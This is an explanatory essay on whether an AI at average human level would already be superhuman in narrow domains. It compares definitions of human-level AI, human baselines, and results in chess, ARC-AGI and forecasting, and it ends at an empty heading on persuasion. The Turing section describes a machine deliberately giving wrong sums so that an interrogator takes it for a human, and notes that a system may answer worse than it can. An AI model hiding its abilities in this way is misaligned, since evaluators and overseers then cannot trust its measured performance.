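# Whether AI at average human level would already be superhuman in narrow domains

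## The claim and where it comes from

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have compared machines with people since the field began. They usually use "human-level AI" to mean a machine that can do roughly everything a human mind can do. Many forecasters think that the first machine to match an average person across all tasks will already be far better than people at some of them. If they are right, the term is misleading, because it suggests a machine about as good as a person at each task.

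The claim is about general AI systems, which work across many domains. A domain is a group of related tasks, such as chess or reading faces, and a narrow system works in only one. Nobody disputes that narrow systems can be superhuman, meaning better than every human at a task. Chess programs matched the best players in the late 1990s and have since surpassed them (Our World in Data, *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world*, 2022). Forecasters disagree about a single system with a broad range of abilities, and about whether "average" would describe it fairly.

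Today's leading candidates for such breadth are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them first to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, then to answer questions and carry out tasks. One model can therefore translate a letter, write a computer program and explain a tax rule. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the common name for a system that would do most or all of what people do with their minds.

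### The statement of 2014

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, stated the claim in *Superintelligence Reading Group* (September 2014). These were her notes for the first week of an online reading group she ran on *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines whose abilities greatly exceed those of humans in virtually every domain. To define "human-level", Grace started with the diversity of mental skills. If the term means at least as good as a human at each of them, she wrote, then in practice the first machine to qualify will be "much better than a human on many of those skills" and might strike people as "very super-human".

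The passage became a standard reference because AI Impacts copied it into *Human-Level AI* (2014), a page of definitions that the project kept revising until 2022. It appears there under the heading "'Human-level' is superhuman". The passage claims that the machine will far exceed people at many particular skills and, more boldly, that the machine as a whole will therefore look superhuman. Someone can accept the first claim and doubt the second, for instance because the skills in which the machine excels turn out to matter little, or because one mediocre skill limits everything that depends on it.

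Grace also drew a figure comparing a machine's skills with a human's. Its caption describes it as an "example of how the first 'human-level' AI may surpass humans in many ways". The modest wording is appropriate because the figure illustrates an idea and contains no measurements of any machine.

She also mentioned another use of "human-level", for a machine that is merely competitive with a person, with some superhuman talents and some missing skills. She set it aside as hard to define. She pointed out that a company may already pay more for a machine than for a worker, and that in this sense even a microscope might count as superhuman.

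The 2014 passage does not explain why the machine should overshoot human level, but Grace (2015) gave a reason a few months later in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*. She argued that if an AI's skills develop independently and at different rates, many of them will be well past human level by the time the last one reaches it. Her example was arithmetic. A human-level AI built in 2015 would have been much better than people at sums, because computers already were. The argument depends heavily on skills developing separately, since skills that rose together would all reach human level at about the same time, leaving little room for overshoot.

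### Placing a machine on a human scale

Testing a claim like Grace's requires numbers, and most of them come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A score of 70 percent doesn't by itself show how a machine compares with people, so researchers may give the same test to a group of people and record their results as a human baseline. The baseline depends heavily on who takes the test. A machine that scores 70 percent can be well above the average adult and well below the average specialist.

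Once there is a baseline, a percentile shows what share of the group a score beats. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around their average. Suppose adults solve 30 sums in ten minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and their scores follow a bell curve. Somebody who solves 40 is one standard deviation above the average, at about the 84th percentile, and somebody who solves 50 is two above, at about the 98th. A computer program that solves 1,000 is 97 standard deviations above the average. Percentiles cannot show the size of that last gap, because no score can beat more than 100 percent of people. This is a reason to use standard deviations to measure how far a machine surpasses people.

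A system's capability profile is its scores across all domains, each placed on the distribution of human scores. A hypothetical system might score 97 standard deviations above the average adult in arithmetic, one above in vocabulary and exactly average in reading faces. It would meet Grace's definition on these tests, because it is at least average in all three domains, but it would also be far beyond human level in arithmetic.

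A single overall number would hide this unevenness. *The shape of AGI*, an essay on what more capable models will look like, likewise says that a model with "50% human performance" at a job will probably be better than humans at some skills and significantly worse at others.

### Turing's deliberate mistakes

An example similar to Grace's arithmetic one appears much earlier, in Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, and tries to work out which is which. The machine does well if the interrogator often gets it wrong.

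Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, saw that arithmetic could expose a machine trying to pass as human. An interrogator could set it some sums, and its "deadly accuracy" would give it away. Turing replied that a machine programmed for the imitation game would not try to get the sums right, but would deliberately make mistakes likely to confuse the interrogator. One of his sample exchanges contains such a mistake. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about thirty seconds receives the answer 105621 instead of the correct 105721.

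Turing also considered the reverse case, in which a man tries to pass for a machine. The man would do poorly, because his arithmetic would be slow and unreliable. Turing raised this in answer to the complaint that the game is unfair to machines, since a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called the complaint a very strong one, and replied only that it would not matter for a machine that played the game well despite the handicap.

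Turing had already imagined a machine that matches a person in conversation and far exceeds one in arithmetic, and he treated this advantage as a routine problem for the programmer. His example also shows that average performance does not establish average ability, because there may be reasons for a system to answer worse than it could.

Turing's example supports only the weakest version of the claim, that a human-level machine running on a digital computer will be superhuman in at least one domain, provided that it can use the computer's arithmetic. Engineers designed digital computers to calculate quickly and exactly, so a machine that converses well enough to win the imitation game gets that skill from its hardware. It does not follow that the same machine would be superhuman at diagnosing illness or persuading a jury, and Turing did not suggest that it would.

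### The claim in 2026

Later writers extended the list beyond arithmetic. The Our World in Data article gives three reasons to expect the first human-level AI to be superhuman in many ways: computers have huge memories, they take in and process information quickly, and machines already outperform people in a growing number of domains, such as chess and Go. Like Grace, the article assumes an AI at least as good as humans in every domain and concludes that it would be much more powerful overall than a human mind.

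By 2026, researchers at a leading AI laboratory could state the claim in passing. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report written mainly at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) study how AI might develop after it reaches human level. They use "AGI" for a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. They write that "the first AGI will already be superhuman on many tasks", reasoning that current models are already superhuman in many respects and are just not general enough yet.

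Genewein and colleagues' claim closely resembles Grace's sentence but rests on a different argument. Grace reasoned about skills that grow at different rates, which would apply to almost any route to human-level AI on which skills grow separately. Genewein and colleagues reason from existing systems, so their inference requires the first AGI to keep the strengths of today's models while its weak points catch up. That seems likely if AGI comes from steadily improving large language models, but less certain if it requires a quite different design. They consider it unclear whether the present approach, even with extensions, is enough to reach AGI. They also list general advantages of digital machines over brains, which would still apply if the design changed.

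Genewein and colleagues reserve the term "artificial general superintelligence" (the ASI of their title) for a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. As a rough benchmark, they suggest tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A program like AlphaGo, which DeepMind built to play the board game Go, does not qualify because it is superhuman in only one domain. Under this definition, a system can be superhuman at many tasks and still be an ordinary AGI, so they are not claiming that the first AGI will be superintelligent. They assert the first half of what Grace asserted but not the second.

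Others predict uneven abilities without tying them to any threshold. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* describes intelligence as having many dimensions, which correlate imperfectly in people and may correlate quite differently in machines. On this view, even if someone could define a human level for each capability, AI would be far above it in some and well below it in others. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls this mixture "strange intelligence" and adds that, within a single domain, an AI can show superhuman insight and also make errors that few humans would.

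Grace's machine differs slightly from these descriptions because her definition rules out any skill below human level. If its skills are uneven, some must therefore be above human level.

### Two questions in one word

People sometimes say that average human level *implies* superhuman ability in some domains. That word combines two questions that have different answers, whether superhuman ability follows from the definition of average human level and whether it results from how engineers build AI.

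The claim is not true by definition. It is logically possible for a machine to score exactly as well as the average adult in every domain. It could be a computer copy of an all-round average brain, running at the speed of the original. This machine would be human-level in Grace's sense, because it is at least as good as the average person at each skill, and an AGI in the sense of Genewein and colleagues, because it is at the median on most cognitive tasks. But it would not surpass the best humans at anything. The example may be far-fetched, but it is consistent, so the conclusion needs a further premise.

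A stricter definition of human-level AI can include some superiority to humans. AI Impacts quotes one from surveys in 2016 and 2022, in which AI researchers answered questions about machines that do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". These machines outperform human workers by definition, but "average human level" is then no longer a natural name for them.

Grace's phrase "in practice" suggests that she meant the claim as an expectation about real machines, so the imaginary machine with a flat profile counts for little against it unless someone is likely to build one. An engineer would have to bring dozens of abilities to the same modest level and hold them there, including abilities like arithmetic that computers have had from the start. Turing's machine could look average at arithmetic only because its programmer had made it get some sums wrong.

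The likelihood of the claim, and how much superhuman ability it predicts, depend on how widely a system's scores vary across domains and how many domains must reach the human average before the system counts as human-level. If scores vary widely, the others will be far above the human average by the time the weakest reaches it, but if they vary little, all of them can be close to the average. Grace required every domain to reach the average, while Genewein and colleagues require only most. A system that is allowed a few bad weaknesses can qualify sooner, when its strengths have had less time to grow.

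## What "average human level" can mean

Grace counts a machine as human-level only if it is at least as good as a person in every domain, while Genewein and colleagues count one that reaches the human median in most domains. "Average human level" could mean either standard, or a third from everyday speech, in which someone who is good at some things and bad at others is about average overall. A capability profile makes the differences exact by scoring a machine in each of a fixed list of domains, in human standard deviations above or below the average person.

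On the *floor reading*, the machine is at average human level if it scores at least zero in every domain. On the *balance reading*, its scores must average zero, so strengths can offset weaknesses, and the average may give some domains more weight than others. On the *majority reading*, the machine must reach the human median in more than half of the domains and can score any amount below it in the rest. If people's scores follow a bell curve, the median equals the mean, so the threshold in each domain is again zero.

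Three invented machines show how far the readings come apart.

| | Uneven machine | Exactly average machine | Machine with two gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | +7 | 0 | 0 |
| Vocabulary | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Letter writing | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading faces | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| Planning a long project | −5 | 0 | −2 |
| Floor reading | fails | passes | fails |
| Balance reading | passes | passes | fails |
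| Majority reading | fails | passes | passes |

The uneven machine's scores add up to zero, so it passes the balance reading. It fails the majority reading because it reaches the average in only two of the five domains. Gaining one standard deviation in letter writing would be enough to pass the majority reading, but to pass the floor reading it would also have to gain three in reading faces and five in planning. Even without those gains, it is almost certainly better at sums than anyone alive, since on a bell curve only about one person in 780 billion would score at least seven standard deviations above the average.

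### Competitive in value

A fourth reading counts a machine as human-level if it is "competitive with a human" in value. Grace set this reading aside because a microscope might qualify. By this standard, the uneven machine might pass at a firm that needs a bookkeeper and fail at one that needs a project manager. As AI Impacts points out, a machine can be worth as much as a person without having any of the traits that make human-level AI interesting, such as agency or a tendency to put people out of work.

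AI Impacts also describes a harder case, in which AI replaces every hairdresser by giving haircuts that are slightly worse but much cheaper. If this doesn't count as human-level, machines could replace all human workers without reaching human level. If it does count, it is hard to say which other machines should be excluded, because many already make things that buyers prefer to the human product.

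The microscope example is a good reason not to define general ability by price. But people lose jobs to machines that do those jobs well enough, whatever else the machines can do. AI Impacts therefore warns that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any machine technically meets the definition.

### The exactly average machine

The machine with five zeros is exactly average on every score. It counts as average human level under the floor, balance and majority readings, so none of them implies superhuman ability by definition. The value reading doesn't either, since an employer could find an exactly average machine worth an average wage.

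Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, imagines a company announcing a human-level AI. You test it by asking it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise your phone number, and it fails at both. Its makers explain that most people can't do these things, so their AI can't either. The story is funny because people expect computers to be able to multiply, but it isn't contradictory.

The claim needs the premise that the machine's abilities are uneven, but what follows from that premise depends on the reading. On the floor reading, which is Grace's, any unevenness must lie above the average. On the balance reading, the highs and lows must cancel out, so an uneven machine is above average at some things and below average at others. On the majority reading, a machine can be uneven without being above average at anything, like the machine with two gaps.

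The size of the spread also matters. A machine that scored at the human average in four domains and one standard deviation above it in the fifth would pass the floor reading, but about one adult in six would still beat it at its best skill.

### Average among whom?

A score of zero marks the average of a particular group, so it can't be interpreted until that group is specified. Most adults have never performed surgery, and many play chess badly or not at all. Compared with all adults, a machine that plays legal and mildly sensible chess is above average, and one that could perform any operation safely would be far above average. Matching the average surgeon or tournament player is much harder.

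Two papers from Google DeepMind use different reference groups. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, take their percentiles among adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare a machine's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, prefer a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of a high-school degree in the United States. They want to capture both the full range of human ability and the knowledge people usually acquire at school. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult" as its standard.

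What follows from "average human level" depends partly on which meaning is chosen. If a machine only equaled the median practitioner in every occupation, half of all surgeons would be better at surgery than it is. But few adults are surgeons, so the machine would still be better at surgery than nearly all adults. Under this definition, the weaker claim that a machine at average human level will be better than most people at some tasks is true by definition for any rare skill. The machine could also work in a wider range of occupations than any person ever has, without being better than every human at any of them.

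If the average is taken across all adults, it is low for specialised skills, and a machine can surpass it early in many of them. The skills that keep the machine below average human level are more likely to be ones that nearly everyone practises daily, such as following a conversation in a noisy room.

### Daniels's airmen

"Average human level" suggests a common sort of person who is about average at everything. In *The "Average Man"?*, Gilbert Daniels (1952) looked for men who were about average on each of ten body measurements useful for designing clothes. He found none among 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel surveyed in 1950. Daniels counted a man as about average on a measurement if it was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. He meant this range to include the middle 25 to 30 percent of the men, but he rounded its limits to whole centimetres, and the actual share ran from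 24 percent for the waist to 42 percent for the neck.

He then applied the measurements one after another. Height left 1,055 men, chest circumference 302 and sleeve length 143. The next six measurements left 73, 28, 12, 6, 3 and 2, and the tenth removed the last two. When Daniels checked a hundred measurements of one of the last two men, only 62 fell in the middle 40 percent of the population, while 29 were below that range and 9 above it.

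None of the four thousand men was average on every measurement, even though the measurements were related in a way that made all-round averageness more common. Big men tend to be big in several places, so 143 men were left after three steps and 12 after six. Going by Daniels's counts, if the measurements had been unrelated, about 82 would have been left after three steps and fewer than two after six.

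Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design*, repeated Daniels's analysis on newer data that included women. They used a slightly wider band of 0.35 standard deviations. Of 6,068 people in a military database, three were average on all ten measurements, and of 2,391 civilians, none were. At the military rate, there would be about 3.9 million such people in the world (the paper's figure of 387.1 million is a hundred times too high), but a random sample will rarely contain one. Pettys-Baker and colleagues connect the original study with cockpit design, as retellings often do. Daniels actually chose his measurements for clothing, but he thought that cockpit measurements would have given much the same result.

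The parts of a mind may be more or less closely related than the parts of a body, so the exact proportions don't carry over. Daniels excluded men who were above average as well as those below it, whereas the floor reading excludes people only for weaknesses. Even so, the floor reading is harder for people to pass than it sounds. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and write that a system above the human median on all ten matches at least half of the human sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but if the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the real share must be higher, but it could reach half only if the same people were in the upper half on every faculty.

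Most people would therefore fall short of average human level under the floor reading. A machine that only just met that standard would be no better than average at anything, yet it would have fewer weaknesses than nearly anyone it might replace.

### The definitions in use

Published definitions of human-level AI differ in these ways, sometimes under the same name. Morris and colleagues rank AI performance in five levels. "Emerging" systems are equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human, "Competent" ones reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" ones the 90th and "Virtuoso" ones the 99th, and "Superhuman" systems outperform all humans. A general system is assigned a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, so "Competent AGI" is a majority reading with practitioners as the reference group. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language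 models to be Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most tasks, and therefore "Emerging AGI" overall.

The word "most" is vague, since it could mean 51 percent of tasks or 95 percent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) also proposes levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that Morris and colleagues classify systems only as narrow or general.

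Morris and colleagues write that a Competent AGI "may have" Superhuman performance on some tasks, but they don't predict it. Genewein and colleagues, who use "AGI" to mean Competent AGI, do predict it. They also describe the bar as the median human, which differs from the median person who has the skill. Nearly all humans can hold a conversation, so the two medians are close for that skill, but the median human would score close to zero on programming.

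Expert surveys have used "high-level machine intelligence" to mean two different things. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the posted text of an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, defines it as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This definition requires ability in most professions, not all, and leaves unclear who the typical human is. Taken literally, it sets a very low bar, because a typical human would be useless at most professions, so respondents may well have pictured a typical member of each profession.

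AI Impacts asked a similar question in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, with what it called a refined definition, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. This changes "most" to "every" and "at least as well" to "better". AI Impacts told respondents to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether the machines were feasible, not whether anybody would adopt them. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the answers of 352 machine-learning researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers, kept the requirement that machines do every task.

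This definition refers to machines in the plural, so a thousand narrow programs, each good at one job, could satisfy it together. It therefore need not describe any single system's capability profile, even though it looks like a stricter floor reading. It is also unclear which workers the machines have to beat. They need not be superhuman at anything if the standard is a typical worker, but they are superhuman at everything by definition if they must beat the best. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) avoided the choice between "most" and "every" by asking when AI systems could do a given percentage of human tasks at or above the level of a typical human.

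A balance reading appears in its purest form in theoretical work. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define a single score for any agent, whether human, animal or machine. They imagine placing the agent in an environment, where it acts, observes the results and collects rewards that add up to no more than 1. Its expected total reward is its performance there. The score adds up its performance over every environment that a computer could simulate, with a weight for each:

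$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment, $E$ is the set of all environments, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

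IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low by this measure, because chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards would score higher, because it would do slightly better than chance almost everywhere. But strengths can offset weaknesses if the weights are large enough. Yampolskiy argues that an agent combining all the narrow systems of 2020 would already have outperformed any person on average across all possible problems. He did not calculate this, and nobody could do so exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. The weights also depend on the computer used to measure program length, as *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) points out. So people can dispute the weights even in the most abstract version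 of the balance reading.

Shane Legg has worked on definitions of all three kinds. Besides the 2007 score, he co-wrote a paper with Morris and colleagues that uses a majority reading, and one with Burnell and colleagues that uses a floor, a profile above the median on all ten faculties. Anyone asking whether "human-level AI" will be superhuman at something therefore needs to know which definition is meant, even within one researcher's work.

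### Whether "human" is too vague

Some writers doubt that any of these bars is well defined. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level intelligence" cannot serve as a theoretical definition, because people differ in upbringing, culture, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or way of adding up abilities. He calls the phrase a sociological comparison. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves unstated which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort are meant. He tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under those based on psychological tests or on how efficiently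 a system learns new skills.

The human standard also changes over time. Genewein and colleagues note that people become more capable as their technology and education improve. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and letting it do the work. To avoid this problem, Genewein and colleagues set the bar for AGI at roughly the median performance of today's individual humans.

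That remedy works more generally. People can later check a forecast if it states which people, tasks and conditions form its baseline. Burnell and colleagues propose giving people and machines the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. Majumdar's own theory allows claims about AGI that specify the tasks, how often each occurs, the measure of performance and the resources available. His objection therefore applies only to claims about human level that don't state a baseline.

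Whether a human-level machine counts as superhuman in a narrow domain can depend on the baseline. Arithmetic is the standard example of a superhuman skill in such a machine. The machine's advantage is overwhelming if the people in the baseline work in their heads. If they have calculators, most of them will get 317 times 913 right, and the machine will have an advantage in speed but very little in accuracy.

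## What "superhuman in a narrow domain" can mean

Strictly, a superhuman system beats every human at a task, but many writers use the word more loosely. *Superhuman?*, an essay written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading language model, uses it for anything better than most humans, or even most experts. In one of its examples, GPT-4 was better than 85 percent of people at helping someone see a painful situation in a different light.

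A system can be called superhuman for beating most people, most practitioners, the best individual or the best organised group, and these standards can differ widely. OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had beaten 90 percent of candidates on the American bar exam, the qualifying test for lawyers. According to a later analysis cited in *Superhuman?*, it would have beaten 69 percent of all candidates and only 48 percent of those who passed.

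Forecasting contests show a similar gap. Metaculus, a website where people predict world events, holds a seasonal tournament called the Metaculus Cup. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot built on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked 33rd against 1,130 human entrants in the spring 2026 cup, in the top 3 percent. But most entrants had answered only some of the questions. Among the 54 who took part most fully, the bot also ranked 33rd, in the lower half.

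A group can outperform each of its members because they know different things and their errors partly cancel out. So a system might beat every individual forecaster and still lose to a good team. Grace's claim about human-level AI doesn't require a machine to beat groups.

### From infrahuman to optimal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed a finer scale in the Arbital article *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*. Most of his examples come from chess.

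| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Can do nothing that its human operators can't | Chess programs in 1966, against a master |
| Infrahuman | Clearly weaker, but capable of surprising moves | Chess programs in 1986, against a master |
| Par-human | Sometimes wins and sometimes loses | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | As good as exceptionally competent people | Chess programs just before 1996 |
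| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess programs in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves its play | Chess programs around 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | Far better than people, or wins in ways they don't understand | Go programs in 2017 |
| Optimal | No better play is possible | Checkers programs in 2007 |

Even after chess programs had overtaken the champions, they were not yet "efficient", because a person working with a program could still improve on its choices. Yudkowsky thought such pairs were starting to lose to programs playing alone by about 2016, though he had no source for the date.

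The grades don't always come in this order. A system might be strongly superhuman without being efficient, if it usually beats human masters easily but occasionally makes a move that they can see is wrong. A system that is superhuman on average may therefore still need checking.

### Speed and cost

A machine can also surpass people by doing work of ordinary quality faster or more cheaply. A forecast from a team of top human forecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. Many customers would choose the machine even if its forecasts were slightly worse.

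The opposite can also happen, when a machine outperforms people but at a very high price. The best-known case is o3, an OpenAI model that attempted the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in December 2024. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview version of o3 solved 87.5 percent of a set of 100 puzzles that the organisers had kept off the internet. *H-ARC* (LeGris and Vong, 2024) had earlier reported an average of 64.2 percent for paid online workers.

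People often compare these two figures, but they come from different puzzles. On the 400 public puzzles that LeGris and Vong used, o3 scored 91.5 percent, so its lead over the average worker was slightly larger than that comparison suggests. It still wasn't superhuman in the strict sense. ARC Prize, which runs the test, found that some of the puzzles o3 failed are straightforward for people.

To get these scores, o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. ARC Prize first estimated the cost at about $3,000 a puzzle, then at possibly $30,000, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. OpenAI never sold this version of o3, so ARC Prize based its estimates on the prices of other models. Its current estimate is $4,560 a puzzle, compared with the roughly $5 a puzzle it had paid people. With six attempts at each puzzle, o3 solved 75.7 percent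 of the hidden puzzles at $26 each.

By 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98 percent on ARC-AGI-1 at 52 cents a puzzle, a result ARC Prize verified. In less than two years, the price of scoring at least 87.5 percent had fallen from about 900 times what ARC Prize paid people to about a tenth of it. Beating the average person had never required paying 900 times the human price, since o3's six-attempt run did so for about five times that price. High cost can keep a new ability from spreading immediately, but it is a poor reason to expect people to stay competitive for long.

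Speed can also improve quality. A forecaster with only an hour must rely on judgment for anything that would take a week to look up. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes language models doing a week of his research in half an hour. He considers their judgment generally worse than a person's, but thinks this matters less when they can base almost every step on past cases and detailed analysis.

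### Breadth

A system doesn't have to be the best at any one skill to do things that no individual can. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia and followed Vatican newsletters to answer another about the Pope's travels. Millions of people can read Amharic and many follow the Vatican, but few forecasters do both.

The share of people who have a given set of skills falls quickly as the set grows. Suppose one adult in 20 is competent in each of eight unrelated fields. Only one in 8,000 would be competent in a given three of them, and only one in about 26 billion in all eight. There are less than a third that many people alive. Real fields overlap (physicists know mathematics, for example), so it would take more than eight to exceed every human's range. But a system that was merely competent in hundreds of fields would have a wider range than any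 human has ever had.

Superiority through breadth holds only against individuals. A firm or university can hire a competent person in each field and have them work together, though they will have meetings and misunderstandings that a single system avoids. Breadth alone makes a system superhuman in a narrow domain only on problems that need many skills at once.

### Where one domain ends

The claim that human-level AI will be superhuman somewhere is trivially true if multiplying ten-digit numbers counts as a domain, because a pocket calculator is already superhuman at that. The claim is informative, and could turn out to be false, when a domain is as broad as the whole of mathematics.

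Small domains also make the other half of the claim, that the AI is at average human level, harder to meet. On the floor reading, a human-level machine must match the average person in every domain. Among millions of tiny domains there will always be some in which it doesn't, such as guessing what a child means by an invented word. Both halves of the claim have to use the same list of domains, so anyone who counts ten-digit multiplication as a strength would have to count these as weaknesses, and then probably no machine would ever reach average human level.

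To count as a domain, an activity should at least involve many different problems, including unfamiliar ones, and people should already treat being good at it as a single skill, for instance by hiring or holding contests for it. Multiplication fails this test because one short procedure solves every case. Chess passes, although little outside the game depends on it. Forecasting and persuasion also pass, and a large advantage in either could affect investments or elections.

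Whether AI is superhuman at forecasting depends on which kinds of forecast are counted. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional questions, such as whether the Democrats will win the next election. A policymaker may care more about a conditional question, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that AI was probably still worse than top humans at these. Forecasts over decades are harder to assess because the results take so long to arrive. AI may therefore be about as good as the best humans at the questions that forecasting tournaments ask, but not at everything that governments want to know about the future.

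### Ceilings

Superhuman performance is impossible at some tasks. Almost anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and even an optimal program can only draw against someone who has.

Chess has much more room for improvement above the best human play. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander measures the computers' lead by the handicap they can give top players. When computers first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap was enough to make them lose again. They can now give away about 2.4 pawns, so the best human play must be at least that far from perfect.

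Some tasks leave little room to beat humans on quality but a lot of room to beat them on speed. A patient person with pencil and paper can multiply two ten-digit numbers correctly, so a computer can't improve on the answer, but it can produce it billions of times faster.

A test can be too limited to measure the highest levels of a skill. *Superhuman?* points out that MMLU, a widely used quiz on many academic subjects, contains so many faulty questions that a perfect score may be impossible. If an expert and a far better machine both score close to the maximum, the test can't show how much better the machine is.

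Weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic, and no amount of intelligence would change that. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many important tasks have similar limits, and that trained people are often already close to them, unlike in chess. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly people who work in teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

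### The dispute over forecasting

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction methods, also thinks that forecasters may be near the limit. The study compared simple statistical models with prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The markets' errors were only about 3 percent smaller than the models' for sports and 6 percent smaller for film revenues. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately make results hard to predict by using salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Professional forecasters answering Metaculus's mostly geopolitical questions improve on a constant guess of 50 percent by about three times as much as the markets did in sports.

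Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters at about 70 percent. His estimates of how far are rough and depend on analogies, including one with chess. If a prediction market gives a 50 percent chance to an event that later happens, he estimates that the best possible AI would, on average, have given it between 54 and 62 percent. That difference could be worth a fortune to a trader, but the AI would still be far from certain about the event. If he is right, AI could be superhuman at forecasting in the strict sense and still be wrong very often.

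In forecasting, AI has at least caught up with strong human competition. In one recent Metaculus Cup, humans took the first two places and Preseen's AI came third, as Alexander reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions extended only about four months ahead. *Tetlock Among the Machines* calls such tournaments "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

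ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern unusual events. The institute interpreted the results as parity rather than a clear lead. It had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it used a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems.

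Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that those superforecasters had worked largely alone and updated their forecasts very little. They normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and research has found that teams do better than individuals. The company has an interest in the outcome, but its objection matters because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction mentions teams. Good Judgment also says in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that it has invited leading AI laboratories to a direct contest and received no reply.

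*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or likely to be soon. That goes too far for forecasting, because AI could match individual forecasters without contradicting their prediction. *AI and Its Consequences* gives a 60 percent chance that AI will meaningfully outperform most trained humans at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. That comparison is with humans working without AI, so AI could beat them without beating the well-equipped teams Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

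### The dispute over persuasion

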